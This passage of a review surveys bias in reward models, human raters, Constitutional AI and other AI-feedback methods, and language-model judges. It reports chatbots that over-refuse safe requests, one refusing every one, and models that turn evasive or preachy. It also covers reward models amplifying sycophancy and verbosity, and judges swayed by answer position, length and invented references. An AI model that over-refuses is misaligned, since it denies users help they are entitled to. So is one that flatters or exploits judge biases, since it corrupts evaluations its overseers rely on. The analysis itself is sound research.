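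That gap can outweigh a difference in quality. Suppose raters choose the better of two equally long answers 55% of the time, which gives the better answer a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the worse answer is longer and the two effects simply add, the worse answer scores about 0.2 higher. A program that keeps the higher-scoring answer will also never pick the shorter of two equally good answers, although raters picked it four times in ten.

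Real raters do seem to lean this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among those raters chose in preference datasets, and that training a language model on the resulting scores enlarges the skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The formula would turn this into a gap of 0.64 if the answers were otherwise equal, but they may not have been, because a list is sometimes clearer.

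The same reasoning applies to flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's opinion and the other is true. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the agreeing answer scores higher if raters tend to prefer it in such pairs. The paper suggests this preference may be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

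### Raters and dialect

The best-known evidence that raters pass on a prejudice comes from toxicity classifiers, which learn from labels on single posts rather than from pairs of answers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A separate program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among black Americans. This likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

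The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. On these tweets, the classifier was therefore harsher than the people it learned from. Part of the gap between the dialects may come from the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute, since raters had labelled a larger share of the tweets in African American English as offensive.

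The correlations don't prove that the raters were prejudiced. The smaller collection came from a search for terms listed in a hate speech database, which might have picked up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues, who gathered five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Part of the original rating therefore came from how workers read the dialect, although some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

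Ratings also depend on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those with more conservative views rated African American English as more toxic. A developer's choice of raters could therefore change the resulting classifier.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar bias in reward models. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the questions and answers into African American English. All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that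 supplied a PIN. It scored the reply with the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of answers higher than the translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the question was in African American English, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to reply to speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. Some speakers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

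The translation may have caused some of the difference. Students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of the respelled text at only 3.01 out of 5, so the reward models may have scored it lower because it read oddly. In another test, people had written both versions of all 2,365 pairs of texts. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. But most of these texts were tweets with no question attached, very unlike what reward models usually score.

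*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty. Eight of the ten reward models it covers scored the two dialects differently on average, but for all ten, the favoured dialect varied by task.

Neither study of reward models traces the difference to raters. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data, and that scarcity, rather than raters' dislike of the dialect, may explain why their models lost accuracy. The evidence that raters pass on a dialect bias is stronger for the older toxicity classifiers than for reward models.

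### Whose opinions the scores match

Raters may also pass on their political and social opinions to reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score each possible reply to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages, using the same exponentials as the Bradley-Terry formula, and compared them with the replies of 60 demographic groups. An agreement score of 1 would mean that a model and a group had identical distributions of opinion.

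Agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model. On a second dataset, which recorded feedback on chatbots, the models' agreement with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But ranking the groups by how well a model matched them gave a similar order for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. Overall, the models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the instruction.

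This order could reflect the raters' opinions, but Elle compared the scores with the answers of survey respondents, not those of the raters. The method could also produce such an order by itself. If a reward model gave every reply nearly the same score, its percentages would be almost even, and it would tend to match whichever group was most evenly divided.

### Values from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, the base model, and training it further on raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that some of the base model's values remain after this training. They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in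 one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The researchers then compared how the models ranked words for what psychologists call "agency", or individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and "communion", or relationships (such as "love" and "family"). Over 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed over 27 negative versions, such as "the worst thing ever". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten replies that a Gemma-based model scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based one "Freedom".

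The same difference already existed in the base models, before any training on preferences. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used a result from the mathematics of reward training. Developers usually reward a model for high scores but penalise it for drifting too far from where it started. The ideal outcome of such training is

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

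reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / base probability) + constant

The formula gives the reward that would turn any language model into any other. The researchers used it to calculate the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, giving little weight to words that neither model was likely to produce. This reward was highest for "Freedom" and almost lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

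The team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see how far preference data could remove the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The team also tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome the difference.

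Even after 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based ones. Other researchers had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained. Their method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may have preserved its values too.

This experiment can show that a bias didn't come from the raters, even without measuring the raters' values. If two reward models learn from identical choices and still differ, they can't both match the people who made those choices, so at least one has a bias that the raters didn't give it. The experiment doesn't show which one. The bias still has a human origin, because base models learn from text that people wrote, but those writers are not the people whom the reward model replaces. One-word replies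 are unlike the answers that reward models normally score, although searches for longer replies gave similar results.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

A single figure for a reward model's bias can hide several large biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models, five of them in depth, in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. One of their tests gives a short context and two continuations, one that repeats a stereotype and one that contradicts it. They report log-odds, the logarithm of how often a model scores the contradiction higher divided by how often it scores the stereotype higher. Zero means the model favours neither overall, and a negative number means it favours stereotypes.

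The popular reward model Skywork-8B had overall log-odds of −0.037, which looks almost neutral. Converting the log-odds back into numbers of pairs shows why.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 154 (64%) | −0.560 |
| Profession | 827 | 478 (58%) | −0.315 |
| Race | 976 | 418 (43%) | +0.289 |
| Religion | 78 | 31 (40%) | +0.416 |
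| All | 2,123 | 1,081 (51%) | −0.037 |

The model leaned towards stereotypes about gender and professions and away from those about race and religion, so these tendencies almost cancelled out in the average. The average also depends on the mix of questions, and the same model would have looked more biased if the test had contained as many pairs about gender as about race.

Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 leaned clearly towards gender stereotypes and none leaned clearly against them. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven against them. The race result seems to depend on the base model. Across a wider set of 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial stereotypes more, but this link disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base family.

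Even two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. A second test changes only the pronoun in a sentence. On this test, the reward model ArmoRM-8B scored male and female versions almost equally, with log-odds of 0.033, but on the first test it had the strongest lean towards gender stereotypes of the five models, at −0.687. Skywork-8B scored male versions higher on the pronoun test, while two other models scored female versions higher.

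A model that avoids stereotypes may also favor irrelevant text. Given a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one, four of the five models scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most in the first test, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it stopped favoring irrelevant sentences, but it also stopped avoiding stereotypes.

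All these figures measure distance from neutrality. The study didn't have people make the same choices, so it can't show whether Skywork-8B leans towards gender stereotypes more or less than human raters do.

### Reward models compared with people

The work on dialect has a similar gap. Mire and colleagues assumed that people would make the same choices after the answers were translated, but did not check this.

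Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people and reward models the same task for five features of writing style. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, more structured, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer than the other. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. Some of this is noise, because three people don't always agree. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of bias. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

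The reward models favoured structured answers about as much as people did and disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of those pairs, so they seem to have inherited this bias without enlarging it. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs and chose the jargon-filled or vague answer far more often than people did. In the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had picked it just 54.4% of the time. This is consistent with a reward model turning a slight tendency into a rule, though the answers with jargon in the training data may also have had better content. The people in the experiment were not the raters who produced the training data, so some of the gap between the models and people may come from differences between these two groups.

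The reward models were no worse than people on flattery, and one chose the flattering version slightly less often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for bias towards agreeing with the user. It added a user's suggested answer to questions with a known solution and checked whether this affected which reply scored higher. All five models showed some bias, but the four newer ones showed much less than the oldest. The study compared the models' choices with the correct answers, so it doesn't show how people would have done.

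Another human baseline comes from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or ideas and choose which they rank higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million of these choices from 12,515 users for *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier study of the same ten Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. They had the models score the same items as replies to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The models' rankings were more similar to each other than to the users' rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the users.

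Some of the largest differences between the users' and models' rankings involved sex and race. Users placed "Black people" at about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. The users' ranking is a poor baseline in some ways, because they were volunteers who may not represent the public, saw pictures that the models did not, and answered a slightly different question. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

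Christian and colleagues suggest that the low rank comes from training reward models to avoid harm. Raters reject hateful answers, which mention some groups far more often than others, so a reward model can learn to mark down the name of the group along with the hatred. If so, raters who rightly reject racist answers can still produce a reward model that gives low scores to any mention of black people.

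## Constitutional training and AI feedback

With AI feedback, a language model compares the pairs of answers, and the rest of the training stays the same. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, from the AI company Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking human raters which answers were harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, which a model used to revise and compare answers.

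### One prompt through the process

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an invented app for doing so.

A program then instructed the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its own answer. The model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program then instructed it to rewrite the answer accordingly, and the new answer advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The program repeated this critique and revision four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. It covered about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written about 42,000 of these, and a model had written the rest.

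The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers so that it would give the better answer straight away. They also included ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers and one principle from a second list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Suppose answer A to the wifi question refuses but suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B only refuses. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 70%, that probability becomes the label. A reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, learns from these labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% label means A should score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B. Finally,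 reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to give answers with high scores.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore restricted every label to between 40% and 60%, which limits the score gap to 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference.

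### Promises and remaining human work

Bai and colleagues wanted supervision that could scale, with models helping people oversee other models, and a chatbot that explained its objections instead of evading questions. They also wanted principles that people could read, since nobody can summarise tens of thousands of labels, and faster iteration, since changing a principle is quicker than collecting new labels.

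Avoiding prejudice was not one of these motives. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* later credited AI feedback with reducing human bias, but the studies it mentions found comparable performance, which does not measure bias.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) comes closest to addressing bias in human raters when it criticizes them for rewarding evasion. Anthropic's earlier chatbot, trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to discuss controversial subjects. When asked "Why are prisons full of Black and Brown people?", it said it could not respond to this content, while the constitutional chatbot described racial disparities in arrests, charges and sentences.

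The raters may not have been at fault, because Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is completely harmless. Their labels look biased only by the later standard, under which a good answer also engages with the question. Hiring more raters would not have helped, because they would have followed the same instructions.

People still did much of the work. They wrote the principles, in a "fairly ad hoc" way according to the paper, and the worked examples showing the models how to apply them. The final reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so people supplied 43% of its labels. Crowdworkers then judged the finished chatbots.

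### The 2022 results

Bai and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace human raters, using 438 pairs of answers. They had written 221 of these for earlier work and added 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored the answers in each pair, while language models chose between them in a multiple-choice question. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger language models considerably, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the reward models.

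The researchers also decided which answer in each pair was right, and they designed some of the new pairs so that the evasive answer was wrong. Reward models trained on ratings that favoured evasion would tend to score lower on those pairs. The test therefore measures agreement with Anthropic's researchers. It can't show whether a model judges people or dialects more fairly than raters do.

For the main test, crowdworkers talked to two chatbots at once and chose the better response at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, across 24 versions of the chatbots. The chatbots trained on AI labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, without losing much helpfulness.

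This comparison gave the AI labels an advantage. The researchers told the crowdworkers judging the chatbots to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the rival chatbot had been trained on human labels collected before that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

### Where bias can enter

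The people who write a constitution have a great deal of influence. Three of the 16 principles for comparing answers mention racism and sexism. One principle is to choose the answer closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and another is to choose the answer least likely to offend "a socially-aware audience". Writers with different politics might have chosen other figures and a different audience.

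Because principles are drawn at random, the list also determines how much weight each idea gets. Each principle decided about 11,400 of the comparisons, so an idea that appears in several principles counts several times. Suppose a frank answer about drugs competes with a bland one. Fifteen principles each give the frank answer a 60% chance of winning, but the one that asks for a "family-friendly" answer gives it 10%. The average is 56.9%, and the frank answer's score advantage falls from 0.41 to 0.28. The draw adds noise to any single pair, but over the whole dataset it consistently reduces the advantage of frank answers, even when every user is an adult.

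One of the paper's examples shows a similar effect. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model revises its answer four times. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, though the answer already does. The fourth is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the program had drawn the principle about children. The last revision leaves out the law. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate, but the revised answers were still usually less harmful than the originals.

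Bias can also come from how the model reads a principle. Mu and colleagues point out that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. The feedback model in the main version was a pretrained language model, so it would have based that decision on whatever it had absorbed from its training text. In the experiments described earlier, Christian and colleagues found that such models differ in how much they favour words about freedom or love even before they are trained on preferences.

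Some of a model's preferences are unrelated to the principles. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer it was shown and ChatGPT the second. Language models also tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, so training on their labels can make a chatbot long-winded. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, matters less here because both answers usually come from the same model.

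Training can exaggerate the behavior that the labels reward. When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbots for too long, some became overly harsh, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help.

### AI labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of replacing the human raters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came closer in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on existing human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then asked people to judge the results. The baseline was the same kind of model before reinforcement learning.

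| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people preferred the two kinds of model about equally in direct comparisons. The difference in harmlessness is significant, but a refusal can count as harmless, so this measure can't show whether the safer model was also more evasive. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which would be a reason to use them even if they were no better.

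Lee and colleagues also measured how often the labelling model chose the same answer as the human rater. On summaries, the model and the rater agreed at most 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% for two people. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are probably easier. The smallest version of PaLM 2 reached only 63% on summaries. The best agreement on the other tasks was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

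The researchers corrected for position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. Suppose a model really favours answer A by 60% to 40% but adds 15 points to whichever answer comes first. It gives A 75% in one order and 45% in the other, and the average is 60%. Averaging doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is the same length in either position.

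Similar average performance can also hide differences between tasks. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels agreed closely with people on some kinds of prompt but were notably weaker on others, mainly because the model was poor at judging which answer was more helpful. Lee and colleagues warned that AI labels could transfer a model's biases to the chatbot and that training could amplify them. For fields such as medicine, law and employment, they recommended trained human experts as the gold standard.

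### Specific rules at OpenAI

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to leave less to the judge's discretion. Their rule-based rewards break a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's morals". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

total = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ

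Each p is one of these probabilities or a combination of them. The researchers fit each weight w so that good answers outrank bad ones. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on human labels. The researchers hand-labelled 518 answers to refine the instructions for the grading model. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

The human raters in the comparison had labelled similar prompts for months and had detailed guidelines for scoring answers from 1 to 7. Yet the first chatbot trained on their labels refused every safe request in the test. OpenAI traced this to gaps in the data. Only a third of the safe requests came with an example of a refusal that raters had given a low score, so high-scoring refusals outnumbered low-scoring ones by three to one. These labels were only 1% of the reward model's data. Even if every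 rating had been correct, the chatbot would still have learned to refuse too much.

The researchers repaired the data by hand and retrained the chatbot. Team members then judged its answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules graded by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% |

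Human labels made the chatbot safer but far more likely to refuse. OpenAI's combined score, which weighs the two columns equally, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. A developer who cared mainly about preventing dangerous answers could reasonably choose the human labels. The gap in refusals was smaller on a public set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The chatbot answered 95.5% of these after training on human labels and 99.5% after training on rules.

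The experiment is good evidence that human labels can push a model consistently in one direction. Mu and colleagues did not measure social prejudice, so the experiment provides little evidence about it. They warned that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' own biases, and suggested combining rules with human data. Somebody also has to decide the policy before the rules can be written, and rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

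### A constitution written by the public

If the people who write a constitution are a source of bias, one remedy is to involve more people in writing it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, hateful statements and those that a constitution couldn't put into effect.

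An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how similar their opinions were. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that did. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 60% of the other would score 0.57, while one supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

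*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than "opaque choices by crowdworkers", but notes that this kind of process still involves majority rule. The scoring protects each of the two large groups from the other, but gives much less protection to a small minority spread across both, whose votes would hardly change either group's percentage.

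About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness.

They then tested both models for social bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that the context doesn't answer, such as which of two people is forgetful when the text gives only their ages. A model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests. Raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by 22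 Elo points, which means it won about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

This study provides the most direct evidence discussed here that changing a constitution can reduce social bias. But it compares only one pair of models, so the nine results are not independent confirmations. The public model was also more likely to decline to give opinions on political questions, and similar caution could lower its bias score on BBQ, where declining to guess is correct. It didn't avoid every sensitive subject, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

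The study compares two constitutions with each other and doesn't compare either with human raters. The researchers also made many decisions themselves, including choosing the starting examples, merging similar statements and turning them into instructions. They didn't ask the public what the model should do when principles conflict, which left that to the model.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

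Anthropic still uses the method, in a much altered form. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a long document that explains the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude draws on it to write training data and rank possible responses. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still critiques and revises its own answers during training, as in 2022.

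The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), changes two of the sources of bias described above. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so a model's existing preferences could affect the wording of the principles as well as their interpretation. Anthropic also explains its reasons instead of giving short commands, which means it relies more on the model's judgement. A company spokesperson told Fortune that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI's rule-based rewards took the opposite approach, at least for safety.

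Anyone can read *Claude's Constitution*, but Anthropic explains in the introduction that the document's primary audience is Claude and that it favours precision over accessibility. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Readers can learn what the company intends, but they need separate tests to find out how the model judges.

### Are people noisy and models biased?

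A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data the reverse. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts much the same idea into formulas:

human score = true quality + ε

AI score = true quality + δ

Here ε is a random error that averages zero, while δ is a fixed error for each answer, such as extra credit for length or confidence. If the formulas are right, a large enough panel of human raters will always be more accurate than a model, because averaging removes random error but not fixed error.

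The formula for the model is roughly right. Preferences for longer answers and for values the base model already favours are systematic, and repeating the question doesn't remove them. But models aren't perfectly consistent either. Feng and colleagues found that a model's verdict can change with the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders removes only this order effect.

The formula for people is wrong because it assumes that human bias is zero. Raters at Anthropic consistently rewarded evasion, and some at OpenAI favoured answers with an American hotline number. Raters studied by Sap and colleagues were harsher on tweets in African American English when they hadn't been told the dialect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) are more careful, describing human feedback as noisy and subjective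 and saying that reward models learn from "potentially biased observations".

The earlier formula for panels is more realistic because it includes both bias and random error for people and models alike. If the raters' bias is as large as the model's, adding more raters doesn't guarantee that the panel will be more accurate than the model.

The evidence therefore supports the summary's claim about models, with some reservations about their consistency, but not its claim that people are unbiased. The textbook's milder claim, that human data is low in bias, could still be true compared with AI data. Testing this would require human and AI labels for the same answers, and a standard independent of both. Lee and colleagues had both kinds of label, but they reported how often the labels agreed, not the direction in which they differed.

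## Language models as judges in evaluation pipelines

After training a model, developers need to find out whether it is better than the previous version or a competitor's model. People usually made that judgment in the studies of AI feedback described above, but developers now often use another language model because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Any bias in the judging model's decisions directly affects the published score.

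### From prompt to ranking

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) defines a model judge by the task it follows, the answers it evaluates and a grading rubric. A developer collects test questions and has each model under evaluation answer them. A program puts a question, the answers and the rubric into a single prompt for the judge. The rubric might list criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, along with an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers.

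The judge either scores one answer at a time or compares two and picks the better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relied mostly on comparisons, because context easily affects scores when the judge has no reference answer. The program then averages the scores or counts the wins to rank the models.

Averaging over many questions removes much of a judge's noise but leaves its bias. Suppose two models are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 69% of the time. If the program always shows the new model's answer first, the new model will win about 69% of the comparisons, however many questions the developer adds.

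### Agreement with people

The main argument for using model judges comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared language models' judgments with those of 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and with those of thousands of Chatbot Arena users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Developers have since used similar agreement rates to justify replacing human raters. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also warned that model judges could favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge itself had written them.

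A judge can have these biases and still agree with people often. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, re-examined the MT-Bench verdicts and found that both GPT-4 and the human experts preferred the longer answer more often. If length swayed both, it also raised their agreement, so part of the 80% agreement may come from a shared bias.

The figure also depends on how researchers count. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They recommend a measure called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

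kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement rate of 85% on MT-Bench reportedly corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of the drop. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), so judges who chose at random would agree about a third of the time, and correcting 85% for this gives 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest, because the 85% leaves out every comparison that the human rater called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that the judge and the rater agreed on about 65% of all comparisons.

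The same corrections would also reduce the experts' agreement with one another, so they don't show that the models do worse than people. But agreement with human preferences is a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranked 20th and picked the right answer 66% of the time, compared with about 96% for the two best judges.

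### How researchers isolate a bias

Ye and colleagues built CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in model judges. Most of the tests start with a pair of answers, change one thing that shouldn't affect which is better, and check whether the judge changes its verdict. In one pair, both answers correctly give the dot product of two vectors as 11, but the second explains it less clearly. To test for position bias, a program swaps the order of the two answers. To test for length bias, a language model pads the weaker answer without adding anything new. To test for authority bias, the model adds an invented reference to a textbook. The program can also attach a label to each answer, such as the name of a famous model or a claim that 90% of people prefer it.

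An inconsistent judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. If a judge changes 15% of its verdicts when a fake reference is added and 9% when the same prompt is repeated, the bias is 6 percentage points.

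CALM adds a reference only to the weaker answer, which catches judges that favor answers with references. A judge that penalizes references would pass, because it would reject the weaker answer for its reference rather than its quality. Lukassen and colleagues added references and padding to the better answer as well as the weaker one.

An October 2026 study compares seven language models with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and writes no text. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models in the study, which may make automated judging much more common.

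### Position, length and authority bias in recent judges

Position bias has shrunk in the best language models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when the answers were swapped than when the same comparison was repeated. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five models from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two older ones. Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's rate of choosing one position departed from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. The researchers had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected these figures.

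Qwen 3 8B was also almost perfectly consistent when given the same prompt again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Its verdicts had a large bias but very little noise, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have rated it among the best judges.

All eight typed decision models had a position bias, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Five of them also sided too often with an answer when told that most people preferred it, but none of the 2026 language models did. Converting a language model into a typed decision model can create this second bias. Two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 when told what most people preferred, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6.

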